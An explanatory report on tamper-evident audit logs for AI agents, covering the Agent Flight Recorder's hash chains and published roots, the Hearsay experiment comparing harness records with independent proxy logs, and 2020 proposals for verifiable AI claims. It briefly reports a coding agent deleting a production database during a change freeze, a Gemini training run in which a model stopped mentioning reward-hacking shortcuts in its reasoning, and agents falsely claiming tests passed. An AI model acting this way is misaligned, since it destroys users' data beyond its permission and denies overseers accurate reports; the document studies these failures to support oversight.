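Copilot's logs had gaps, but nobody had altered the entries in them. An operator in a dispute might want to alter its log. Suppose a software firm runs a coding agent for an online shop, and the shop's order history disappears. The firm has the only log of what the agent did. If the agent deleted the orders, the firm could change one line before handing over the log, and the shop would probably never know.

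*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log designed for disputes like this. In one example, Jason Lemkin reported in 2025 that an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted a production database, the live copy that a business depends on, when no changes were allowed.

The Agent Flight Recorder uses standard cryptography, most of it decades old. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a service that would prove when a digital document existed. Each certificate would include a hash from the previous one, so the service could not insert a backdated document without breaking the sequence. In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey used hash chains to protect the older entries in an audit log from an intruder who takes over the computer. In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed how to use Merkle trees to check one entry in a very long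 log with only a few hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues combined these methods with a format made for agents and measured the result.

### What each entry contains

A log that contains only commands and times might show the shop that something deleted its orders, but not whether a person had approved the deletion. The Flight Recorder stores eight kinds of information about each action:

- Intent: the tool the model proposed to use, and the details it supplied.
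- Policy evaluation: which automatic safety rules checked the proposal, whether each one allowed it, denied it or referred it to someone, and which version of the policy applied.
- Human approval: whether a person authorised the action, who and when, and the wording of the request that person saw.
- Execution: the command that actually ran.
- Effects: what changed, such as a returned value, an error or a difference in the data.
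- Context provenance: the documents and earlier results the agent used, and whether it was working in a development, staging (test) or production system.
- Code provenance: hashes of the agent's program and of the tools and add-ons it had loaded.
- Delegation provenance: which other agent asked for the action, where that request appears in the other agent's log, and how much authority came with it.

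Recording intent separately from execution helps locate a fault. If the model proposed deleting a table in the test system and the command ran in production, the mistake is probably in the harness. The effects field is for the observable outcome and leaves out the agent's interpretation. This matters when an agent gives a false account of its work.

The approval and delegation fields record who authorised an action. They are needed because an agent may hold a valid password for a database even though nobody asked it to delete anything there. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human who authorised it, and to contest it afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and found few documented systems that reliably allow this from end to end. Bindschaedler and colleagues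 recommend that each approval carry a digital signature tied to the specific action, because otherwise an operator could type in an approver's name.

### Why the log leaves out the model's reasoning

The Flight Recorder deliberately omits the reasoning that many models write out before they act, even though an investigator would want to read it. Bindschaedler and colleagues give several reasons: the form of the reasoning varies between companies and model versions, it may contain private information or trade secrets, and a model's supplier may forbid customers to log it.

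An accident at Google suggests another reason not to rely on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the company unintentionally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) to a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

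*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports Google's explanation. The first run was small and did not produce a model that Google offers to customers, so it shows that training can have this effect but not how common the effect is.

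Leaving out the reasoning still deprives investigators of useful leads. Even at the end of Google's run, the model's reasoning mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. An operator could keep the reasoning in a separate file for investigators, as long as nobody assumes that something didn't happen because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

### How the log is built

The recorder first writes each event in a fixed format. Otherwise, two programs could store the same event with its fields in different orders and get different hashes.

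The recorder then separates the event's content from a short record of it. The content, which may include customers' data, can go into encrypted storage. The record has a sequence number, the time, the name of the tool, a hash of the content and the hash of the previous record, so the records form a hash chain.

After a fixed number of events, the recorder closes the batch, called an epoch, and builds a Merkle tree from it. It hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing step until one value remains. This value, the Merkle root, depends on every record in the batch.

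The recorder then links the batch to the previous one. If Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t and H is the hash function, the epoch root is:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

The sign ‖ means the recorder joins the two values end to end before hashing them. The first batch has no previous root, so the recorder uses a string of zeros instead. Each root depends on the one before, so a reader can detect if an operator has deleted a whole batch.

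Finally, the recorder publishes Rₜ somewhere the operator cannot change it. This step is called anchoring. The root is only 32 bytes and does not reveal what the agent did.

### An example with four events

Suppose the firm's agent takes four actions for the shop, and the recorder puts them in one batch:

1. It reads a request to clear out old test data.
2. It lists the databases it can reach.
3. It deletes the table of orders in the production system.
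4. It sends a message that the work is finished.

The recorder hashes the four records to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It combines the first two hashes into A and the last two into B, and then combines A and B into the Merkle root, M. It combines M with the previous epoch root, P, to get the new root, R, which it publishes that day.

A month later, the firm changes the third event so that the deletion appears to have happened in the staging system. The content no longer matches the hash in record 3, so the firm changes that hash too. But record 4 still contains the old hash, h₃, so anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch.

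The firm can repair this by putting the new h₃ into record 4 and recalculating everything that follows:

| Value | How the recorder calculates it | After the firm's changes |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | Hashes of records 1 and 2 | Same |
| A | H(h₁ ‖ h₂) | Same |
| h₃ | Hash of record 3 | Different |
| h₄ | Hash of record 4, which contains h₃ | Different |
| B | H(h₃ ‖ h₄) | Different |
| M | H(A ‖ B) | Different |
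| R | H(M ‖ P) | Different from the published root |

The altered log is now internally consistent, so a reader with nothing to compare it to will find no fault. But the firm cannot change the root it published a month ago, and the new R does not match that root.

The tree also lets an honest firm prove that one event belongs to the batch without showing the other three. For event 3, the firm gives the shop record 3 and two hashes, h₄ and A. The shop hashes the record to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get B, and combines A with B to get M. The root P is public, so the shop can then calculate R and compare it with the published value. The proof grows slowly with the size of the batch, from seven hashes for 100 events to 20 for a million.

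This proves that the record is genuine, but the shop also needs to read the content. The recorder can encrypt each event with a separate key, so the firm can disclose event 3 and keep the others private. The others won't stay private if a court orders the firm to hand over the key for the whole batch, because anyone with that key can calculate the key for every event in it.

### Where to publish the root

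Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain so that no single participant can rewrite it. They compare this with four other arrangements, which differ mainly in whom a reader has to trust:

| Where the root goes | What a reader has to trust | When this is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere outside the operator | The operator | Internal audits, with storage that does not allow rewriting |
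| A summary signed by the operator | The operator's signing key | The reader trusts the signer, or keeps each summary as it arrives |
| A transparency log | Whoever runs the log | Both sides agreed on the log in advance |
| A time-stamping authority | The authority | Both sides agreed on the authority in advance |
| A public blockchain | The blockchain | The two sides never agreed on an intermediary |

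Amazon's cloud business signs summaries of its CloudTrail logs. A customer investigating its own staff can reasonably rely on these summaries, but they are weaker evidence in a dispute with Amazon.

The Medicare breach is closer to the last row, because OpenAI and Services Australia had no reason to agree beforehand on whose log to trust. If OpenAI had published a root covering the agent's run in June, the agency could have checked in September whether the records had changed since. It still would not have known whether they included every request the agent sent to the portal.

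Even with the blockchain, the two sides need some agreement. A reader has to know which account on the blockchain belongs to the operator's recorder, and the operator still has to hand over the record, the content and the hashes. If the operator refuses, the root proves only that some log existed. The shop and the firm already have a contract, so they could instead name a time-stamping authority in it, or the firm could email each root to the shop. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that the alternatives may be cheaper and simpler when the two sides have agreed on an auditor.

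### How the prototype performed

The researchers tested a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code, mainly on computer-generated sequences of up to 10,000 actions, such as file edits, database queries and approvals. They started with a plain log and added one part of the system at a time to see what each part contributed.

They then tampered with a log of 10,000 events in four ways, at ten different positions. They edited an event, deleted one, swapped the order of events, and created a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the history and shows them to different people. The table gives the share of attempts that the system detected:

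| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the final event because no later record contained its hash. There were no false alarms.

These scores are what the mathematics predicts, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The edits must have been fairly careless, because the chain would not have caught a forger who recalculated all the later hashes. The fork is closer to what the firm did to the shop's log. Each version of a forked history is internally consistent, and only the comparison with a published root exposed the false one.

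The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and stored 512 bytes per event. A plain log took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the added protection and detail account for roughly half of each figure. An agent usually waits far longer than 48 microseconds for a website or database to respond. Preparing a root for publication took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, but it happens only once per batch, and the recorder could send the root in the background.

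Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent. The full system took about 14 microseconds longer per event than the plain log. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the runs contained only 38 events in total. None of the events was an approval or a delegation, so the researchers tested those two fields only on invented data.

Publishing the roots for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in bulk, compared with $6,885 directly on Ethereum. The researchers measured the computation on a test network and calculated the prices from assumed fees, so the real cost will vary. Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for someone to alter events before publication. If an agent takes one action a second, batches of 100 produce a new root every 100 seconds. Batches of ten would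 shorten that to ten seconds and raise the cost to $22.95.

The separate fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, the researchers looked for the safety check on one destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the policy field returned just the correct match. The researchers caution that they wrote the questions themselves and compared their system with a plain log, not with a mature auditing product.

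### Events that never reach the recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals. If an agent reaches a database by a route that bypasses the recorder, there is no record to hash. The published roots can expose a missing batch, but not an event the recorder never received. There is also experimental evidence that sealed agent logs can be false.

For the shop, a valid record of the deletion would therefore be strong evidence that the firm's agent deleted the orders, but a valid log with no deletion in it would be much weaker evidence that the agent did not.

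The researchers suggest a partial remedy that they have not yet built. The program the agent uses to call its tools could run in a trusted execution environment, and an attestation could show that it was a published version that records every call. The shop would then have to trust the chip rather than trust the firm to leave the recorder on, but the TEE.fail researchers obtained attestation keys from chips of this kind. The agent might also be able to act without going through the attested program.

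The Flight Recorder also can't guarantee the truth of anything written after an intruder takes over the machine it runs on, because he can make it record false entries that pass every check. He may also be able to rewrite entries made since the last published root. If that root was published at 14:04 and he broke in at 14:05, the log is reliable up to 14:04.

Operators can exploit the same gap by publishing late. Someone outside has to notice when a root is late, and the system does not provide anyone to do this. If the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps working and the unprotected period grows. A published root also cannot replace a backup, because nobody can recover a lost log from its hash.

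### Other proposed formats

A common format would be useful because the delegation field refers to another agent's log, which may belong to a different company. If the two companies use incompatible formats, an investigator may be unable to follow a request from one log to the other.

In 2026, R. Sharif submitted a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the draft describes a hash-chained log with optional signatures, but has no Merkle trees, published roots or evaluation. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and Sharif's is an individual proposal, not a standard. The same is true of any competing draft that the IETF has not adopted. Small projects such as AI Action Ledger and ProofTrail use their own designs. For now, a company's claim that its log is "based on an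 IETF draft" is little evidence that other companies will be able to read it.

### Signatures on records kept for years

A dispute may begin years after an agent acted, so the cryptography has to stay secure for as long as the records are kept. Two announcements in late 2026 gave operators reason to check whether it will.

In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old version of a common method for signatures and encryption. Digg reported that one involves bypassing older protections on digital signatures, and the other involves breaking 1024-bit keys in bulk. An organisation that still holds records signed with 1024-bit RSA should look for other evidence that they are genuine.

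The second announcement was broader but much less specific. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in part of the internet's cryptography. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods based on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

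The statement names no algorithms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that it leaves open whether the weaknesses affect elliptic-curve mathematics, on which bitcoin's signatures depend. The Flight Recorder signs its blockchain transactions with a method from the same family, so its users cannot tell whether the findings concern them. The statement also leaves open whether the findings concern hash functions. It does not justify rejecting existing records, but it is a reason not to rely solely on a single signature for the next ten years.

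A signature does not prove when it was made. If someone breaks a signature method in 2031, a forger could sign a false record that year and date it 2026. Readers would have trouble telling backdated forgeries from genuine records, even though the genuine signatures were sound when they were made.

A published root can help with this. If the operator published a root in 2026 that covers the signed record, the record must have existed by then, before anyone could forge the signature. A forger in 2031 could not add a record to the old root without also breaking the hash function. This works only while the place of publication remains secure, which is a concern for blockchains because they also rely on signatures.

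Operators can also renew the protection by signing old records again with a post-quantum method and publishing a new root that covers both signatures. They have to do this while the original signature is still secure, because a new signature added later would protect a forgery just as well as a genuine record.

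## An experiment on checking the records AI agents leave

The Agent Flight Recorder would not have helped if the firm's harness had never recorded the deletion of the shop's orders. To test how serious this problem is in practice, Dai and colleagues asked whether someone who was absent during an agent's run can check what happened from the harness's record, and whether a second record, made outside the harness, would help. Their title, *Hearsay*, refers to the legal rule that a party cannot offer its own out-of-court statement in its favour to prove that the statement is true.

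### How the experiment worked

The researchers first examined the source code of 16 frameworks, which are software packages for running agents. They then used five of them, all designed for programming, to run agents on 14 tasks. Eight tasks recreate faults from real business systems in small projects with invented data. In one, a "dry run" option that should change nothing still writes data. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of faults in open-source software. Each run could last up to seven minutes.

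The 140 main runs used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, with two runs for each combination of task and harness. The researchers repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and later did 84 more with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses. During every run, separate software recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, the processes that ran and the files that changed.

Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then read the harnesses' records of the main runs. Each model had to list the agent's steps, name the fault, say whether the agent had fixed it, and judge whether anyone had altered the record. The models also had to quote the passages that supported their answers, so that a program could look up who had written each passage. Thirty-three people did parts of the same work.

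To study alteration, the researchers edited copies of 115 records. They deleted an entry from 46 copies, rewrote one in 28 and added a false one to 41. Their editing program at first left traces, such as duplicated identifiers. They improved it until Claude, shown the original and the edited copy side by side, identified the edited one only 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. A DeepSeek model was still right 61% of the time.

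The researchers wrote down their rules and predictions before each experiment and list every prediction that failed. Of the 59 predictions about the later experiments, 45 held as written. The researchers added a few measures after seeing results, including the share of evidence that came from outside the harness, but they say which ones.

### Sixteen frameworks, no outside check

For each framework, a Claude model looked for a record that an outsider could check against something the software had not written. It had to cite a file and line for every finding, and the majority of three separate readings decided each result. No framework had such a record. Three had a partial version, an audit log that a reader could use only by trusting the software that wrote it. Fourteen of the 16 either kept no lasting record of a run, or rewrote or deleted its record in normal use.

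A DeepSeek model read the same code and also found no framework that met the standard. People rechecked some of the audit's other judgements but not these, so the result depends on how two AI models read source code. The result is still fairly credible, because a system for outside checks would need visible parts, such as code that sends hashes somewhere else.

The audit included well-known tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI but left out Anthropic's Claude Code, whose source code is not public. It covered only the software as published, and a company could add external record-keeping. Dai and colleagues suggest that developers have had little reason to build record-keeping into their tools, because the people who report problems to them were present at the run, unlike someone investigating later.

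### Valid hash chains on false records

To test how useful a seal would be, the researchers made one harness, aider, write false records while it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph, never produced by the model, with the claim that all the tests had passed. The researchers sealed the harness's record with a hash chain, and the chain verified in all 28 runs because every hash matched what the harness had written.

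SWE-agent, whose runs Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed to test the Flight Recorder, produced incomplete records even without any interference. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 19 of its 28 records lacked at least one tool call that the model had sent, and 37 of 412 calls were missing in total. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of these because the model sent several at once, and 14 because they included a setting that SWE-agent does not accept. The researchers could not explain the other two. SWE-agent reported the rejections to the model but recorded neither the rejections nor the rejected calls.

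A rejected call changes nothing, so the omitted calls probably had little effect on the outcome of the runs. But omitting them could matter a great deal in an investigation. If an agent tried to delete a database and the harness rejected the command, a log without the attempt would make the agent look more careful than it was.

Of 395 unaltered records from all the runs, the researchers found 33 that could mislead a reader. In these, the harness had either dropped something the model produced or labeled its own text as the model's. SWE-agent wrote 31 of the 33 and aider wrote two.

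### What readers could tell from the records

The records were good enough to diagnose faults. Claude named the right fault in 91% of the main runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. With only the finished code, their rates were 17%, 3% and 14%. Five people who read one record for each task named the right fault in 11 of 14 cases by majority vote.

These scores depend on who marks the answers. The researchers used the majority verdict of three AI graders. The strictest grader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was also one of the readers. By its marks alone, Claude would have scored 72%, DeepSeek 59% and Gemini 49%. People who marked a sample of the answers were also stricter than the majority verdict. Claude may also have had an advantage in reading runs driven by the same model, since its score fell to 83% on DeepSeek's runs and 88% on GPT-5.5's.

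The readers had much less evidence for what the agent did along the way. Only 16% to 22% of each model's citations were to text from outside the harness, and all of these were to two files the researchers had supplied: the output of the failing test before the run and a list of the final code changes. Those files can establish what was wrong and what changed, but not how the agent made the changes. Fewer than one in ten citations about the agent's steps were to text from outside the harness.

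The models also overrated their evidence. Gemini described 96% of its citations as resting on more than the agent's own words, but the program that traced them found that only 41% did. DeepSeek's figures were 94% and 48%, and Claude's were 87% and 69%. In a long log, it is easy to confuse the agent's own claims with other evidence. In one record, a tool's output listed a test file as unchanged, and the agent then wrote that all checks had passed, which was only its opinion of its own work.

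None of the readers reliably spotted altered records. The table shows how often each one flagged altered and clean copies, and how its success varied with the type of alteration. The results for people use the majority verdict of three readers per copy.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged | Omissions flagged | Rewrites flagged | Fabrications flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
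| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| People | 37% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini caught the most alterations largely because it flagged so many records. Some of its false alarms came from placeholders the researchers had substituted for repeated text. Claude was the best at telling altered records from clean ones. The researchers had predicted results close to chance, and all the models did better than that.

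Even Claude would not be much use to an auditor. Suppose she has 100 records and somebody has altered ten of them. Claude would flag about five of the ten, but also about five of the 90 clean ones, so about half of its warnings would be wrong. A panel of people would find about four of the ten and wrongly flag nine clean records.

The wording of the question also affected Claude's answers. When the researchers asked it to explain what had happened in the 14 aider runs with the invented paragraph, it quoted the paragraph every time as the agent's report. When they asked directly whether the record was faithful, it identified the invented paragraph every time. But it then also called five of 13 honest records unfaithful, and it caught seven of the 14 records with a missing reply, which is little better than that false alarm rate.

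### Comparing two records

Dai and colleagues tested a remedy that does not depend on a reader's suspicion. It uses an independent record and a program that compares it with the harness's own:

1. A proxy, a program that passes on traffic, sits between the harness and the model. It copies the model's messages and tool calls, and the tool results that the harness sends back to the model.
2. Other software notes which processes run on the machine, whether each one reports success or failure when it ends, and which files change.
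3. A third program copies the harness's record as it grows, so that a later edit will not match the copy.
4. All three put their entries in a table that they can add to but not change. A hash chain links the entries, and an outside authority timestamps the latest hash.
5. After the run, one check takes each message, tool call and tool result that passed through the proxy and looks for it in the harness's record. If it isn't there, the harness may have left it out.
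6. A reverse check takes each such item in the harness's record and looks for it in the proxy's log. If it isn't there, the harness may have invented or rewritten it.

If the firm's harness had left out the command that deleted the shop's orders, the check for omissions would reveal it. If the harness had added a warning from the model to the firm about the risk, the reverse check would show that the model never sent one. The comparison does not cover what the user typed, so it could not show whether anyone had approved the deletion.

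*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) also recommends checking agents' logs against outside records in both directions, as auditors do with a company's books.

The system has about 230 lines of code. Each harness stores its records differently, so the reverse check also needs 15 to 26 lines of matching rules for each one. The proxy added about a millisecond to each call to the model.

In the 28 false aider records that had passed the hash-chain test, the comparison found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented paragraphs. In the original version of this test, the harness could have bypassed the proxy or added entries to the independent record. The researchers blocked both routes, repeated the test and got the same result.

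### How many alterations the comparison caught

The researchers had developed most of their matching rules on the 115 edited copies that the readers saw, so they needed other records for a fair test. They edited records from the DeepSeek runs, which happened to give another 115 altered copies, and then 66 records from the GPT-5.5 runs:

| | DeepSeek runs | GPT-5.5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions reported | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
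| Rewrites reported | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
| Fabrications reported | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| All alterations reported | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 |
| False alarms on clean records | 37 or 1 of 115 | 0 of 84 |

The two figures for false alarms come from different ways of treating entries that a harness has good reason to write but never sends to the model. For example, when a run ends, the harness may record the last tool's result without sending it, because the model has finished. The reverse check would report this result as a possible fabrication, so the researchers exempted this kind of entry and several others.

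They named three exemptions before they read any of the DeepSeek records. With only those, the comparison raised false alarms on 37 of the 115 clean records. They later added four more, one for something they had already seen in the main runs and three after reading the new records. With all seven, it raised one false alarm.

Of the 37 false alarms, 27 came from the last tool result in SWE-agent's records. The researchers had already exempted the same kind of entry for another harness, so it was reasonable to exempt it here. But they did so after seeing the test records, so the higher figure is the better guide to how the comparison will perform on a harness whose records nobody has studied.

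The GPT-5.5 runs test the finished rules more fairly, because the researchers settled every rule before the first run. The comparison raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. It reported missing entries in 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, but the harness really had dropped those tool calls.

Exemptions could also make a check too lenient. To test for this, the researchers compared each of 199 clean records with the independent record of a different task. The check found mismatches in all 199. It also found mismatches in all 190 cases where they could use the independent record from another run of the same task.

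They later extended the GPT-5.5 test to the two remaining harnesses without changing the rules. The comparison detected 52 of 56 further alterations and again raised no false alarm on a clean record. They corrected that count because their registered scoring program could not properly read one harness's exported database and found only three of its eight omissions. In a separate adversarial test, 35 of 100 fabrications by a model that knew the rules passed the original check, but none of 50 passed a repaired version.

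In a small experiment with financial agents, Khatchadourian (2026, *DFAH-Bench*) deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs and compared each record with a second one. The comparison flagged every deletion and no unchanged record. However, both records came from the same running process, so the experiment did not test independent record-keeping. It also shows why an investigator can't find omissions by running the agent again. After the deletions, the records of repeated runs still agreed perfectly because they all lacked the same calls.

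These scores are high, but they come from programming tasks that lasted a few minutes. An agent that works for days may summarise old messages, shorten long files and restart after crashes. Entries of this kind caused many of the mismatches in the short runs, so longer runs will probably need more exemptions. Each exemption could let a real alteration go unreported.

### When the harness misinforms the model

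The proxy records what the harness sends to the model. If the harness reports a failed test as passed, both to the model and in its own record, that record will match the proxy's, and comparing the two will not reveal the false report.

Dai and colleagues tried this in 14 runs, and the harness reported a failed test as passed in 11 of them. The record of processes exposed all 11, because it showed that the test program had ended in failure. Checking it produced no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the one rewrite that the comparison missed had also changed a failed test to a passed one. The harness had never sent that result to the model, so it was not in the proxy's log. A record of how the process ended could have exposed it.

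The process record isn't enough by itself either. It doesn't show what the model wrote, and it misses tool calls that the harness rejects, because those never start a process. Only the proxy could show that SWE-agent had dropped such calls.

Despite the false results, the model had repaired the code so that the test passed at the end of 12 of the 14 runs. The researchers had predicted that at least half would end in failure. With only the harness's record of the other two runs, Claude correctly reported that the fault remained, but with the independent record as well, it wrongly reported a repair. Two runs are too few to show a pattern, but they suggest that operators should run the comparison automatically instead of just giving investigators a second log to read.

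In the main runs, the independent record hardly changed how often the models named the right fault, but it gave them better evidence. The share of Claude's citations that came from outside the harness rose from 22% to 34%, and the other two models' shares rose by about five percentage points.

### Who keeps the independent record

In the experiment, one operator ran the harness, the proxy and the table of entries. This arrangement can catch a faulty or rigged harness but not a dishonest operator, who could remove the protection on the table and delete entries. If the firm kept both records of its agent's work, the shop would still have to trust the firm. The shop could rely less on the firm's honesty if the shop ran the proxy itself or if the two companies chose someone else to run it.

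The model's provider may also have a copy. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 calls to the model within 24 hours. Every copy was identical to the proxy's log, so the comparison gave the same results with either one. This was the only part of the experiment in which an outside organisation held the evidence, and it suggests that a provider's copy could reveal that an operator had altered the proxy's log.

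For the two harnesses the researchers added later, OpenAI returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. All of these copies matched, but there was no outside evidence for the other calls. A provider also sees only its traffic with the harness. If the harness sends the model a false result, the provider's copy will contain the same false result.

Providers do not keep these copies for long. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, unless the law or a safety concern requires longer. It also lets approved customers choose "zero data retention", and then ignores any request to store their calls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires 30 days' retention from business customers who use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because some attacks become visible only across several requests. OpenAI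 was testing a way to detect such attacks without keeping the customer's data.

Thirty days would have been too short for Services Australia, which heard about the Medicare breach nearly three months after it happened. A provider's copy also would not have been independent in that case, because OpenAI both operated the agent and supplied its model.

### Storage and privacy

The independent record has to hold a copy of the harness's record as well as the traffic and process entries. For the GPT-5.5 runs, this content was 1.08 times the size of the harness's records. The system stored 2.78 times their size, because two of the three harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step and the copying program saved each version. Saving only the new part would take less storage, but even the larger amount is probably manageable for text records.

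The risk to privacy is harder to reduce. Dai and colleagues worked with invented data and open-source code, but an agent in a real company handles passwords, customers' details and employees' messages, and a second full record duplicates all of them. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined the logs of 45 real coding sessions and found 1,326 entries, in 16 of the sessions, that contained text resembling a password or access key. Only 208 of the matches were high-confidence, and these involved five different keys, but one working key may be enough for a thief.

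Making the independent record tamper-evident adds to the problem because it also makes data hard to delete. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) warns that such logs concentrate regulated data in the part of a system that is hardest to change. Encryption helps protect the data from outsiders, but whoever holds the key can still read everything, and the key holder for an audit log is usually the party being audited. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends limiting who may read such logs, for what purpose and for how long, and providing a way to extract only the evidence that a dispute requires.

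Khan and K S avoid storing sensitive text by leaving all content out of their own log, which takes up a fifth of the space of the originals. But the comparison that exposed the false aider records requires the text of each message. An operator could instead store a hash of each message, which would still show that a message was missing but not what it said. Hashes would also trigger an alarm when a harness had only shortened a long file. The shop could learn that the firm's log lacked a command without learning whether that command deleted the orders.

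## Proposals for making claims about AI checkable

Comparing two records can settle a precise question, such as whether an agent's log is missing a message the model sent. Companies' public statements about their AI systems are rarely that precise. By 2020, more than 80 organisations working on AI, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published principles for developing it responsibly, but outsiders had few ways to check whether the organisations followed them.

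In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued that AI developers should earn trust by making claims that other people can test, and looked for practical ways to make this possible. They compared this to air travel, where passengers rely on the technology, laws and institutions that keep flying safe rather than on the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. This is a looser standard than mathematical proof. A company's promise to follow its published rules on using data fits the definition fairly well, since an auditor could find a breach. Developers' promises to act in society's interests fit less well, because it is hard to think of a finding that would refute them.

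### Ten proposals from 2020

The report recommends ten mechanisms, which it divides into institutions, software and hardware:

| Group | Mechanism | How it could help people check claims |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | Independent experts examine confidential information |
| Institutions | Red-team exercises | Specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses |
| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Outsiders earn rewards for reporting flaws |
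| Institutions | Incident sharing | Companies publish cases of harm or near-harm |
| Software | Audit trails | Investigators trace how people built a system and what it did |
| Software | Interpretability | Researchers study how a model reaches its outputs |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Technical limits on access to data support promises of privacy |
| Hardware | Secure hardware for AI | Chips isolate data and models and support attestation |
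| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | An auditor can notice computing that a company has not reported |
| Hardware | Computing power for universities | Academics can repeat and test companies' results |

An audit trail is a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation, and possibly also in its design and testing. Brundage and his co-authors argued that AI systems lacked such logs, so nobody could hold developers accountable for later claims about those systems. Their model was the flight data recorder, which stores several types of data every second for accident investigators to use. They wanted AI trails to start much earlier, with the decision about what problem the system should solve, and to continue through training and up to any accident.

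Companies could already log code changes, training runs and a model's outputs. The report asked standards bodies to work with companies and academics to decide which of these logs to require, weighing efficiency, completeness and protection against tampering. It asked them to start with safety-critical uses and recommended that the standards be free for anyone to read.

Six years later, the main standards were still unfinished. By September 2026 an international standard on logging by AI systems had reached its final draft, and a European one was awaiting approval. Yue Zhao and colleagues discuss both in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* but could not read either text.

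The proposal on secure hardware has made more progress. In 2020 ordinary processors had trusted execution environments, but developers were moving their largest models to specialised chips that lacked them. In one early test, training a small image-recognition model inside a protected environment on an ordinary processor took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data and reached 90.8% accuracy, compared with 12.3 minutes and 92.4% without protection. These losses were tolerable, but ordinary processors could not supply enough computing power for the largest models. Adding protection to AI chips required new security engineering for each design, which is expensive for a manufacturer that sells few chips and replaces them quickly.

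According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, such chips could, for example, let a customer check that a cloud company was running the model she had paid for rather than a weaker one, or let a developer prove that a model never left a particular chip. Nvidia's AI processors now have this kind of protection, and Apple relies on it for the part of Private Cloud Compute that runs in Google's cloud. The 2020 paper also warned that researchers had already broken the assumptions behind some protected processors, and the TEE.fail researchers did so again in 2025.

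Progress on third-party auditing has been slower. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI companies still rely on public information and products. Companies that grant deeper access usually do so under individual contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. It is not yet feasible to reach the highest level, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

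Three of the other proposals have had partial successors. OpenAI now publishes some incidents voluntarily, though the 2020 report had already noted that a company would need another way to show that it was sharing all of them. Apple's rewards for breaking into Private Cloud Compute resemble the proposed bounties but cover security rather than bias. The reviewers of Google's Private AI Compute found that computing on encrypted data, one of the privacy techniques in the 2020 report, is still far too slow for large models.

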